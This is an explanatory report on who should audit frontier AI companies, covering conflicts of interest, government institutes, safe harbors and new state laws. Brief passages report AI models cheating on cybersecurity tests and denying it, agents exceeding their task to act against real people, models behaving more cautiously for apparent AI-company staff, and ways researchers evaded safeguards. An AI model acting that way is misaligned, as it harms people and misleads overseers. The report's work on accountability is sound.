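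The remaining concern is credibility. Brundage and colleagues argue that letting companies grade "their own homework" has a mixed record in many industries. How much this matters depends on who is reading the audit. A competent internal auditor may be the best person to tell the example company's board what to repair, but the bank has much less reason to rely on an employee of the seller, however honest.

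### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX is a difficult case for anyone who wants employees to check their employer's work. Two of these aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down after a faulty reading from a single sensor. The US aviation regulator, the FAA, had authorised Boeing employees to do much of the certification work on its behalf.

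These employees had the advantages claimed for insiders. They could see the design, were involved before the aircraft entered service, and worked with the engineers. In 2020 an investigation by the US House transport committee described several cases in which authorised employees had failed to alert the FAA to possible safety or certification problems. Access was not enough, because important information stayed inside the company.

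The comparison with internal audit is imperfect. Boeing's authorised employees stood in for a regulator, whereas an internal auditor reports to a board and need not replace any outside check. Boeing managers also supervised them, an arrangement the three lines model is meant to prevent. One disaster cannot show that checks by insiders generally fail. Raji and colleagues put the rate of commercial airline accidents at about one per two million flights, and credit manufacturers and airlines as well as regulators for that record. After the crashes, Congress tightened the FAA's supervision of delegated work but did not abolish delegation.

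In another respect, the comparison makes internal auditing at AI companies look stronger than it is. The FAA had detailed standards for aircraft and the power to ground them. An AI company's internal auditors may have only the company's own policy to work from, and if they keep quiet about a problem, there may be no regulator able to notice it.

### Internal audit at AI companies today

Little is publicly known about how much internal auditing AI companies do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored the twelve companies' policies on internal auditing. Seven scored zero, including those of OpenAI, Meta and Amazon. Microsoft scored highest, with 50 per cent, because its policy is subject to the company's "independent internal audit", though it is unclear whether the auditors examine AI risks or only compliance with procedures. Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 scored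 25 per cent, and Google DeepMind and xAI 10 per cent.

These scores measure written commitments, so a company that scored zero may still have internal auditors. Schuett noted in 2022 that the big technology companies all seemed to have an internal audit function. But these departments have traditionally concentrated on finance, and having one is little evidence that anyone in it can judge a test of a frontier model. In his later paper, based on public information up to 2024, Schuett found no sign of an internal audit function at any frontier developer.

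Some companies have teams that do part of an internal auditor's job. Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team has an explicit mandate to show how the company's methods for making models behave as intended could fail. Schuett mentions it as a possible template for the technical side of internal audit. A full internal audit function would also examine security, release decisions and whether the company follows its own rules.

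Outside pressure may lead more companies to create internal audit functions. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to make someone responsible for assurance about how they handle systemic risks, and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body. Signatories can choose who does the work. Stan reports that the six companies that promised to hire external auditors have also set January dates for board reviews. Directors who take those reviews seriously will want to know whether management's figures are reliable, but at most of these companies it is not publicly known who is responsible for telling them.

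## External auditors: firms, nonprofits, governments and outside investigators

If the bank has little reason to rely on an employee of the company, it can turn to four kinds of outside auditor. They differ in what they can see, what can stop them from speaking, and whom they answer to.

| Kind of outsider | What it can usually see | What can limit what it says | Whom it answers to |
|---|---|---|---|
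| Commercial firm under contract | Whatever the contract allows | Confidentiality terms; the client's choice of scope | Its client and its owners |
| Nonprofit under contract | Whatever the agreement allows, sometimes including internal documents and staff | Redactions; the risk that the company won't invite it back | Its board and donors |
| Government body | What companies volunteer, or what the law lets it demand | Secrecy rules; political pressure | Ministers or other officials |
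| Outside investigator | The public product, public records, leaks and users' experiences | Suspended accounts; legal threats | Its readers, employer or members |

Commercial firms tend to publish little. The law firm Luminos.Law markets much of its work as "privileged and confidential", so Birhane and colleagues could not tell what effect it had. They know more about the consultancy ORCAA's audit for HireVue, which sells software for assessing job applicants. HireVue commissioned the audit and defined its scope. It later announced that it would stop analysing applicants' faces, but only after a privacy group had complained to the US Federal Trade Commission. Critics accused HireVue of misrepresenting ORCAA's analysis, and found the audit too general to support any specific demand. Large firms are now moving into frontier AI. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent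 Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic has partnered with the consultancy Accenture to create a full-service evaluation practice, which is too new to judge by its findings.

The nonprofit METR has been able to disagree with Anthropic publicly, as it did over the company's early-warning threshold. But Anthropic's redactions kept most of the best evidence out of METR's later study of the company's research.

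Only some government bodies can demand evidence from companies. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, can investigate and punish companies, and it fined TikTok £12.7 million for misusing children's data. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models before release, has no such powers and has to ask for evidence, but it still produces uncomfortable findings. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July 2026 that all five frontier models AISI tested for cheating on cybersecurity tasks had cheated, and that most did not admit it when asked.

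Outside investigators have found weaknesses using only public access. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) lists many examples. Some researchers got past safeguards by writing in languages that few people use online, and others removed the safeguards through companies' services for customising their models.

### Does being outside make an auditor independent?

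Brundage and colleagues argue that outsiders can challenge assumptions that a company's staff share. An auditor who works with several companies can also carry good practice from one to another and notice a weakness they all have. Neither benefit requires the auditor to be independent. But an outsider is more credible than an employee only if they are willing and able to report bad news, and working for a different organisation does not guarantee that.

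Enron and Wirecard both had outside auditors, and both collapsed in accounting scandals. Brundage and colleagues use them to illustrate what can happen when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients.

Refusing payment solves only part of the problem, because the auditor still needs the company's permission to see anything private. Kalkar and colleagues point out that frontier companies largely control what gets assessed, who tests it, what becomes public and how people interpret the results. Companies have also set very short deadlines. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites work suggesting that such conditions favour quick, quantitative tests over slower studies of how a system affects people.

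A company that controls which audits are published can mislead readers even if every auditor is honest. Suppose half of all models are unsafe, and a competent auditor catches 80 per cent of the unsafe ones and never fails a safe one. If the auditor always publishes, a model that passes has a 17 per cent chance of being unsafe. Now suppose the company hires three such auditors and publishes only the most favourable report. If the auditors' mistakes are independent, an unsafe model has a 49 per cent chance of passing at least one audit. A model with a published pass then has a 33 per cent chance of being unsafe, almost twice as high as before.

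Outside auditors are therefore not always independent. They are free of the pressure of being on the company's payroll, but they can still depend on the company for money, access or permission to publish. The bank should trust an outsider's report more than an employee's if the outsider chose the tests and was free to publish a failure. If the company controlled both, the outsider's report may deserve little more trust than the employee's. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could do more to protect AI companies than people.

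### Public or private auditors?

Brundage and colleagues want private auditors, both commercial and nonprofit, to do most of the work, even though a government could avoid some of these conflicts by doing the auditing itself. They argue that most governments struggle to hire and keep enough specialists, and to adapt as quickly as the companies do. They also worry about concentrating power in governments, which will already be regulating AI and using it for national security. In their scheme, the government would set minimum standards for auditors, supervise them and punish negligent work.

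Several of the paper's co-authors work for organisations that could carry out such audits, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions. This is a reason to look at evidence from elsewhere, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) looked at nine auditing regimes, mostly American, and divided each audit into three steps: designing it, collecting evidence and judging that evidence. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in every step. For devices that use radio frequencies, private auditors collect and judge the security evidence, and public bodies only check the auditors. Public bodies tended to do more where the information was sensitive, compliance was expensive to verify, the risks were uncertain and other people could suffer serious harm.

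Frontier AI has all four features, so Stein and colleagues want public bodies to take part directly in the most safety-critical model tests, especially those that require access to a model's inner workings. They think private auditors could handle governance, security and tests through an API more efficiently, under public oversight. For the example company, a government institute would test how well the model can plan a cyberattack without its filter, and a private firm would check who can copy the weights.

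This study is better evidence of what governments do than of what works, because it did not measure whether the nine regimes were effective, and a regime can last for decades without working well. Stein and colleagues also estimate that a public auditor in the United States or the EU might need hundreds of employees, though they call their estimates rough.

Both papers recommend a mixture of public and private auditing, with the government supervising the private auditors. They differ mainly on who should test the most dangerous capabilities. The recent history of the British and American institutes provides some support for each position.

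#### The UK AI Security Institute

AISI is the best evidence that a government can acquire the necessary skills. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities and attracting top technical staff despite paying less than the private sector. Several other national institutes and independent evaluators use its testing software, Inspect. AISI's success weakens the claim that expertise has to be private, though it doesn't show that most governments could build a similar institute.

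AISI's access is much less secure. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had reviewed them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) gives the reason as "Because they're American companies". *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described it as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. In October, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that the White House had changed its mind. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, which could be long enough to miss the whole pre-release testing period, and AISI had no legal right to object.

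AISI has also had a serious accident. During a cybersecurity test, AI agents with internet access went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people. AISI reported the incident in August 2026 and paused its riskiest cyber tests. On 1 October, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its work after tightening internet controls, adding live monitoring and reassessing the design of its tests. Other organisations had similar incidents, so this is a weak argument for private auditors in particular, but it does show that anyone who tests dangerous capabilities also needs someone to check their safety precautions.

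#### The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The American institute worked with AISI on early tests of unreleased models, and Brundage and colleagues report that companies fixed safety problems the two institutes found. The American institute has since been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and it now has closer ties to politicians.

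CAISSI belongs to the Commerce Department. In October 2026, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. They would answer to two officials there whom the Commerce Secretary had invited to help manage the centre. A month later, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) adds that the centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research.

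The criteria are also hard to see. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the White House had finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but had not released it. The bank therefore cannot learn much from knowing that CAISSI has tested a model. Brundage and colleagues have a similar concern about government auditing. A government that wants its own companies to stay ahead has a reason to prefer favourable results, just as a paying client does.

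Still, relying only on private auditors would not solve the problem AISI ran into, because they also depend on voluntary access. The case for public testing of the most dangerous capabilities seems strong where the law guarantees the tester access and protects it from interference by ministers. Neither institute has both protections. Until one does, relying on a single auditor, public or private, would be unwise.

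### What outside investigators add

Investigators who have no agreement with the company can test things that no company would have proposed and publish the results without asking permission. They are also numerous, which matters because a company with a dozen testers will miss problems that appear only in certain languages, professions or countries, while some of its millions of users will run into them.

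An investigator with an ordinary account may also see behaviour closer to what customers get. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes an experiment that the nonprofit lab Transluce reported in August 2026. Its researchers gave frontier models the same tasks but varied who appeared to be asking. When the user seemed to work for an AI company, the answers tended to be more cautious and the reasoning longer and more critical. The effects were small on average, but they suggest that company staff and auditors who identify themselves may see more cautious behaviour than customers do.

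An outside investigator cannot be sure which part of a system produced a result. Longpre and colleagues note that when a chatbot declines a request, an outsider often cannot tell whether the model refused or a filter blocked the request.

#### Legal threats and safe harbors

Testing safeguards usually means asking for things a company forbids. Someone who sends the example chatbot 3,000 requests for help with cyberattacks is probably breaking its terms of service, whatever their motive. The company could close the account or sue.

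Longpre and colleagues report that companies have suspended researchers' accounts without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal. They also describe researchers who choose milder tests to avoid trouble, or who share serious findings only with close contacts. They base these reports on informal discussions among themselves and their colleagues, which show that the problem exists but not how common it is.

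Their proposed remedy is a safe harbor, a promise of protection for people who follow agreed rules. In the legal part, the company promises not to sue over good-faith research that follows its vulnerability disclosure policy. The technical part protects researchers' accounts. Both are necessary, because a researcher who is safe from a lawsuit but has lost their account still can't do the work.

One objection to protecting researchers' accounts is that criminals would claim to be researchers, and a company may not be able to tell a test from an attack in its logs. Longpre and colleagues suggest letting trusted universities or nonprofits decide which researchers get protected accounts, or giving suspended researchers a transparent appeal. The first option deals better with impostors, but a freelance journalist may know nobody at a trusted university. Anyone who is suspended can use the second,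 but only after their work has stopped.

A company's promise also cannot bind prosecutors. The US Department of Justice announced in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge good-faith security research, but its definition concerns security flaws, so it may not cover a researcher who studies a model's racial bias or its advice about self-harm. Brundage and colleagues support both company promises and safe harbors written into policy, provided that researchers follow established good practice and somebody remains liable for any harm.

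#### Coordinated reporting of flaws

Investigators who are protected from lawsuits still have to decide whom to tell about a finding and when. Suppose an investigator discovers that splitting a cyberattack into ten harmless-looking requests defeats the example company's filter. The same method may work on other companies' models. Telling only the example company would leave the others exposed, but publishing the method immediately would help criminals.

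Longpre and colleagues addressed this problem in a second paper, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). They proposed rules of conduct for researchers and a standard form for reporting flaws that would let companies reproduce and rank them quickly. They also asked companies to run disclosure programmes that cover many kinds of flaw and include a safe harbor, and called for shared infrastructure to pass each report to everyone the flaw might affect.

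In the example, the investigator would send one report, the affected companies would get time to repair their filters, and the report would then be published. The arrangement needs a deadline, because otherwise a company could keep a report secret indefinitely by saying it was still working on a repair.

### Which audits lead to accountability?

Birhane and colleagues compared academic audits with the work of journalists, campaign groups, governments, law firms and consultancies. They found that journalists had the most impact, though they usually worked from outside and lacked the best access. Reporting by ProPublica and The Markup helped bring about a settlement that made Facebook stop using an advertising tool for housing. It also helped end the use of an algorithm for allocating liver transplants that favoured rich, urban patients. Campaign groups were also effective, often in court.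 The American Civil Liberties Union won an order stopping cuts to benefits that an algorithm had set for people with developmental disabilities in Idaho.

The effects of academic audits were often unclear, and consultancies left little public record of their work. But Birhane and colleagues conclude that an audit's goal, target, design, scope and communication seem to matter more than the type of auditor or the timing. Journalists and campaigners usually name a company, describe who suffered and ask for something specific. Some university researchers have done the same. *Gender Shades*, a study of commercial face analysis, led to improvements in the products.

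This comparison is biased towards visible effects. Newspaper investigations are published, but there may be no public record when an internal auditor persuades a company to cancel a dangerous product. The researchers also chose prominent outlets and organisations, and counted media coverage as one form of impact. Most of the systems were hiring tools, public services and online platforms, where victims can often come forward. If a frontier model's weights are poorly protected, there are no victims to come forward until someone steals them. The finding is a good reason to make audits specific and public, but it is weak evidence that journalists can replace auditors who can see inside the company.

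### When auditors rely on each other

Internal and external auditors can save each other a great deal of work. An external auditor at the example company needs a list of its 40 systems, its past test results and its incident records, which an internal auditor may already have collected. In return, the external auditor can try attacks that the company's staff had not thought of and report findings that managers cannot dismiss as office politics.

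In financial auditing, the international standard ISA 610 lets an external auditor use the work of a company's internal auditors if it judges them to be objective, competent and systematic. The external auditor remains solely responsible for the audit opinion.

Audits of different things can also build on each other. *A Blueprint for Auditing Generative AI* (Mökander, Curl and Kshirsagar, 2024) proposes separate audits of the company's governance, of the model before release, and of each product built on it. The bank could then commission an audit of its own chatbot without paying to test the underlying model again. But it would need to check that the earlier audit covered the model in the form it uses, with or without the company's filter.

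An external auditor who relies on the internal auditor's work may miss whatever the internal auditor missed. Suppose the internal auditor has a 20 per cent chance of missing an unprotected copy of the weights, and an external auditor working separately has a 30 per cent chance. Both will miss it only 6 per cent of the time. If the external auditor looks only where the internal auditor has already looked, the chance that both miss it is at least 20 per cent, so the second audit adds no protection against the first auditor's mistakes.

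Reliance can also be circular. If Anthropic's board took METR's 2025 review of the sabotage report as outside confirmation of what Anthropic's staff had told METR, the board would partly be relying on the company's own staff.

External auditors can reduce this risk by choosing a sample of the internal tests to repeat themselves and telling readers which conclusions rest on the company's work. They also need some evidence that did not come from the people they are checking. At the example company, they could compare the list of 40 systems with the computing bills. They should look first at any server the company is paying for that is not on the list.

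## Who chooses, pays and supervises the auditor

An external auditor who finds an undeclared server at the example company still has to decide whether to report it. The report would embarrass the company, which has usually chosen the auditor, pays the fee and can hire someone else next year. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) wrote in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that they knew of no audit market that worked differently.

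### What an honest report costs the auditor

Suppose the example company pays its auditor $2 million a year and the auditor expects to keep the work for five years, earning $10 million in total. If an unfavourable report brings a 50 per cent chance of losing the client, honesty costs the auditor $5 million on average. A regulator or a court may find out that the auditor was lenient, but a 5 per cent chance of a $20 million penalty has an expected cost of only $1 million. An auditor who cares only about money is therefore $4 million better off, on average, being lenient.

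If a third party assigned the auditor at random and the company could not dismiss it, a bad report would no longer cost the auditor any fees. Leniency would gain it nothing and still carry the expected penalty of $1 million, so a penalty that was far too weak before would now be enough. If the company kept its choice of auditor, the chance of getting caught would have to rise above 25 per cent, or the penalty above $100 million, to have the same effect. The company could still offer a bribe, but the bribe would have to exceed $1 million, and bribing an auditor is much more brazen than declining to renew a contract.

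This calculation is crude because it counts fees rather than profit. If only a fifth of the fees is profit, honesty costs the auditor $1 million and the two risks are equal. The calculation also leaves out professional pride and the value of a reputation for honesty. But an auditor can favour a client without calculating anything, and Brundage and colleagues warn that the bias may be unconscious.

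Credit ratings provide some evidence that the amount at stake matters. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia, who compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the agency paid by companies seemed to have more business at stake, though the agencies may also have differed in other ways.

### The Gujarat trial

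The best evidence comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state has required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. Auditors visit three times a year, measure pollutants in the wastewater and boiler smoke, and report to the plant and the state regulator.

The plants chose and paid their auditors. Auditors did have to renew their certification every two years, could lose it for false reports, and could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But their average fee was about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480), well below the estimated cost of taking the required measurements at most plants, so some auditors were probably not taking them all.

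Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system in 2009 and 2010. They randomly assigned 233 of the 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat to the new system and left the other 240 under the old one.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who pays | The plant, at a price it negotiates | A central fund, at a flat 45,000 rupees in the first year |
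| Who checks the auditor | The regulator, with little follow-up | Engineering colleges, which repeat a random 20 per cent of readings without warning |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, fees of 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on how well the auditor's readings match the repeats |

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to some plants under the old system, so the researchers could compare the auditors' honesty between the two groups.

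Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as within the legal limit. For particles in boiler smoke, they reported 93 per cent of plants as compliant, but 59 per cent of the colleges' readings were over the limit. The auditors' figures clustered just below the limit, where they were presumably least likely to attract attention.

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported differently in each, so the improvement did not come simply from better auditors joining the scheme.

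About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The share of readings within the limit barely moved because the reductions came from the dirtiest plants, for which the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off the electricity. The estimated reduction shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers cap a few very high readings from plants under the old system. They tentatively put the costs of the reform at $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300.

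The main weakness is that the researchers introduced the changes as a package, so nobody can tell how much random assignment contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers did not test this with a randomised comparison. The study also covered only two years, and the researchers acknowledge that the colleges might eventually have begun to collude with the auditors.

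They argue that the changes depended on each other. Without checks, an auditor could take the higher fee and keep inventing readings. Checks alone would be weak, because a reputation for leniency would still attract clients. Checks alone could also fall short in the running example. Suppose the company still chooses its auditor, but there is a 20 per cent chance that a second auditor repeats the work and exposes any leniency. Combined with the original 5 per cent risk, this makes the chance of getting caught 24 per cent. The expected penalty is then $4.8 million, still slightly less than the $5 million at stake.

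### A market with few companies and few auditors

Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial, but very few organisations can audit the largest frontier AI companies, of which there are perhaps half a dozen. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialist nonprofits and government institutes employ only a few hundred people to evaluate frontier AI. They estimate that METR has 21 to 50 staff and that Apollo Research, which mainly tests models for deception, has 15 to 20.

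A random draw may not work with so few candidates. Suppose three organisations could audit the example company, but one helped design its filter and another has just hired several of the company's former employees. Excluding those two for conflicts of interest leaves only one candidate. The candidates also specialise, so a draw that ignores expertise could assign biologists to inspect the security of the model's weights.

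Auditors also need time to learn how a complicated company works, and Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning them to such companies for longer than a year. Longer assignments seem sensible for frontier AI, since METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic on a single question.

Random assignment protects the auditor only if the company cannot retaliate in other ways. An AI company that cannot dismiss its auditor can still answer questions slowly or withhold documents, and in a small market the two will probably work together again. Somebody must therefore have the power to make the company give the auditor access.

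The repeat checks would work better for some parts of an AI audit than for others. Two competent teams measuring the same chimney should get similar readings, and two teams sending the same 3,000 requests to a chatbot should get similar refusal rates. But if a second team disagrees with the first about whether managers take security seriously, that doesn't show the first team was dishonest.

One advantage of a concentrated market may be that each auditor has a more valuable reputation to protect. Duflo and colleagues accept this argument but note that American experience suggests reputation is unreliable without regulatory oversight.

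The basic finding probably applies to AI auditors too, because they face the same conflict over fees, but the 80 per cent figure may not. Even honest audits might not make AI companies safer because, unlike Gujarat's dirtiest plants, they may have no regulator to fear.

### Enron and the supervision of accountants

A large audit firm with many clients can still have a serious conflict of interest. Enron, an American energy company, went bankrupt in December 2001 after publishing accounts that hid much of its debt. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, was one of the world's five largest accountancy firms. Enron paid Andersen about $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for consultancy and other non-audit work. The total was less than 1 per cent of Andersen's worldwide revenue, but it was very important to the partners who handled the account.

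Andersen collapsed soon afterwards. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* uses the case to show that a single fraud can destroy an auditor. But the threat of ruin did not stop Andersen from approving Enron's accounts. Even a huge penalty may not deter auditors who think it very unlikely, so somebody also has to inspect ordinary audits before there is a scandal.

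Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to oversee the auditors of public companies. The PCAOB is a private nonprofit corporation supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator. It registers audit firms, sets their standards, inspects samples of their work, and can investigate and fine them. The law that created it also restricted what else auditors could sell to their audit clients. But companies still pay their auditors, and Congress declined to make them change auditors periodically, although three former SEC chairmen had recommended it.

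Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for frontier AI. It would be a nonprofit that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have the final say over its standards.

Such a body can also become weaker. A new PCAOB standard for audit firms' quality control takes effect on 15 December 2026, according to Hagy (2026), in *PCAOB shares Q&A on QC 1000*. But Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules* reports that the board has proposed withdrawing parts of the rules, including a requirement that the largest firms hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality control. The board also plans to close its Office of the Investor Advocate, according to Cohn (2026), in *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*. These changes may save money without making audits worse, but they would reduce outside scrutiny of auditors,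 and the board could propose them without another act of Congress.

### Remedies and their drawbacks

*Pooled funding.* If six AI companies each paid $2 million a year into a common fund, no auditor would depend on one company for its fees. Brundage and colleagues mention funds run by regulators, levies on the industry, and payment by insurers or business customers. But if an industry body controls the fund, the companies still choose their auditors collectively, and they may all prefer lenient ones. Insurers have a strong reason to want accurate audits, but only for losses they cover, and some are seeking permission to exclude AI risks. The paper recommends none of these models yet because there is little evidence about them.

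Having a third party assign the auditor takes the choice away from the company but gives that power to the third party. A government might choose a lenient auditor for a national champion and a hostile one for a company that has criticised it. Drawing auditors at random from a published list would make this harder, though companies and auditors would lobby over who gets on the list.

A fixed-term contract that the company cannot end early protects the auditor while it lasts. If the contract is renewable, the auditor is again under pressure to please the company as the term nears its end, and if it isn't, the auditor must leave just when it has learned how the company works. Compulsory rotation can also achieve less than expected. Gujarat's plants had to change auditors after three years, yet false reports were common, probably because lenient auditors could easily find other clients.

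*Cooling-off periods.* An auditor who hopes for a well-paid job at the example company has a reason to judge it leniently, whoever pays the audit fee. Brundage and colleagues therefore want a waiting period for people moving in either direction between AI companies and auditors. But recent employees of AI companies are among the few people who know how frontier models are built. Barring them only from auditing their former employer would exclude far fewer of them from each audit than barring them from all audits.

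Auditors could disclose their fees, shareholdings and other contracts with the company they audit. This is easy, but a bank that learns of a $2 million fee can't tell how much the money influenced the report, and every other auditor may be taking similar fees. Disclosure probably works better for ties that an auditor can give up, such as a consultancy contract.

Courts could hold negligent auditors liable for the harm that follows. In the running example, the penalty would have to exceed $100 million to outweigh the lost fees. A penalty that large might deter a nonprofit with 40 employees no more than a smaller one that would also bankrupt it. The nonprofit might refuse to do audits, or hedge its conclusions so heavily that nobody could rely on them. Liability works better for large firms with assets and insurance.

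*Accreditation.* An accreditation body checks that auditors are competent and impartial, and can withdraw its approval. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, says that the White House accord under which the six companies promised external audits doesn't define who is qualified or what independence requires. Desai's firm sells accredited assurance and would benefit from stricter rules, but she is right about the gap. It is hard to fill because, as the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns, it is still notoriously difficult to design AI evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure. An accreditation body could confirm that an auditor follows its procedures and keeps good records without knowing whether those procedures would reveal a dangerous model.

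### The new state laws

In September 2026 California enacted two laws that regulate AI auditors but do not require any AI company to hire one. Under the first, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), only registered auditors may offer or carry out a "covered AI audit" from 1 January 2029. Such an audit examines the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. Auditors must describe their methods and any accreditation they hold, but need not pass a competence test to register.

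AB 1405 also sets rules on independence. Auditors may not examine their own work or have an interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their judgement, although reasonable pay for the audit does not count. They may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, had a significant role at the company in the matter under audit. Individual auditors may not seek or accept a job with the company during the audit. An earlier draft would have also barred them from taking one for 12 months afterwards. Without that rule, they can apply as soon as the audit ends.

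The second law, SB 813, creates a voluntary scheme in which the state can designate auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks as independent verification organisations (IVOs). The text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to publish criteria and decide how it would suspend or remove an IVO. An IVO may accept market-rate payment from the company it assesses, but the payment cannot depend on the result.

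This rule prevents only the crudest form of the conflict. The example company must pay its auditor the same $2 million whatever the report finds, but it could hire someone else the following year, so the auditor would still have $5 million at stake.

The legislature also dropped SB 813's legal protections for AI companies. An early draft would have given the maker of a certified model a defence against lawsuits over injuries or property damage. A later draft would have had courts presume that the maker had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence but does not settle the case. The change was probably wise, because the protections would have given companies another reason to look for a lenient auditor, but it also gives them less reason to use the voluntary scheme.

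Virginia has done much less. The original bill, summarised in VPAP's *HB797* (2026), would have let a state agency license IVOs. The final version, in the Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026), only requires a legislative commission to study whether such a framework is feasible and what effects it would have. *Evaluate Framework for Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), a state budget amendment, provides $25,000 for the study. The Transparency Coalition overstates HB 797 by describing it as an instruction to recommend licensing legislation.

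### Could licensing close the market?

Licensing may keep out good auditors along with bad ones. Large firms can easily pay the fees and hire staff to handle paperwork and compliance, but a university group or a new nonprofit may not be able to. If few auditors remain, they can charge more, and companies will find it harder to replace one that does poor work. Desai warns that expensive assurance would also exclude smaller AI developers.

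AB 1405 gives California's licensed accountants an advantage by treating them as meeting its independence and reporting rules if they follow their own professional standards. Accountants have long experience of managing conflicts of interest, but this does not qualify them to test a frontier model.

Another risk is capture, in which the people a regulator supervises gain control of its rules. SB 813 requires the state to consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers know the systems well, but their employers have an interest in criteria that are easy to meet. Promoters of the model also have influence, since the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom, an organisation that advocates IVOs, as the source of the bill. None of this shows that anyone has captured the process, and legislators often need outside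 experts to help write technical laws.

A journalist who tests a public chatbot is probably not conducting a covered AI audit under AB 1405, but a nonprofit that investigates whether a company's internal controls satisfy state law might be. The state should clarify whether such a nonprofit would need to register.

The argument for some control over who can audit is that otherwise a company can hire whoever is most willing to please. Such control was not enough in Gujarat, where the auditors were already certified when they invented their readings. The old system there lacked anyone who regularly repeated their work.

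It would therefore make sense to keep registration cheap and spend most of the supervisor's budget on repeating a random sample of audits. AB 1405 does not require such checks. It lets the state investigate a registered auditor after a report of misconduct, but a company is unlikely to report an auditor for being too lenient. The most useful reports would probably come from the auditor's employees, whom the law protects from retaliation.

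## How much the auditor needs to see

An independent auditor can still miss a problem if the company doesn't give them the access needed to find it. A customer account is enough to count the example chatbot's refusals, but neither an account nor a copy of the model's weights shows which employees can copy those weights.

### Kinds of access

Researchers describe an auditor's access to a model with three terms borrowed from software testing. Black-box access lets the auditor choose inputs and read the outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities the model gives to possible next words or some of its activations (the internal numbers it computes while handling a request). White-box access lets the auditor see the whole model, including its weights and all its activations, and fine-tune it (train it further on new examples).

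*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) adds "outside-the-box" access to what surrounds the model, such as training data, code, documents and the company's own test results. Security logs and staff interviews also fit this category.

| Access | Claims it can support | Claims it cannot support |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | This system complied with this share of these requests; a particular failure exists | No other failures exist; the model is safe without its filter |
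| Grey-box | The model came close to complying; some replies look like lies | The company trained the model responsibly; further training would not bring out dangerous abilities |
| White-box | The model resists attacks designed with its weights; a little extra training does not restore abilities the company tried to remove | Nobody else can copy the weights; the company follows its own rules |
| What surrounds the model | Only certain employees can copy the weights; the company used, or left out, certain data | The finished model behaves safely |

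In practice, an auditor's access tends to depend on their relationship to the company. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) says that a company's own teams typically have white-box access, trusted outside auditors have grey-box access, and independent researchers have only black-box access.

Access to documents helps an auditor only if the developer wrote and kept them. Verma and colleagues note that AI developers often regard record-keeping as slow and optional. If the example company deletes its access logs after 30 days, even an auditor who can read every remaining log can't tell who copied the weights last spring.

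### Why start with black-box access?

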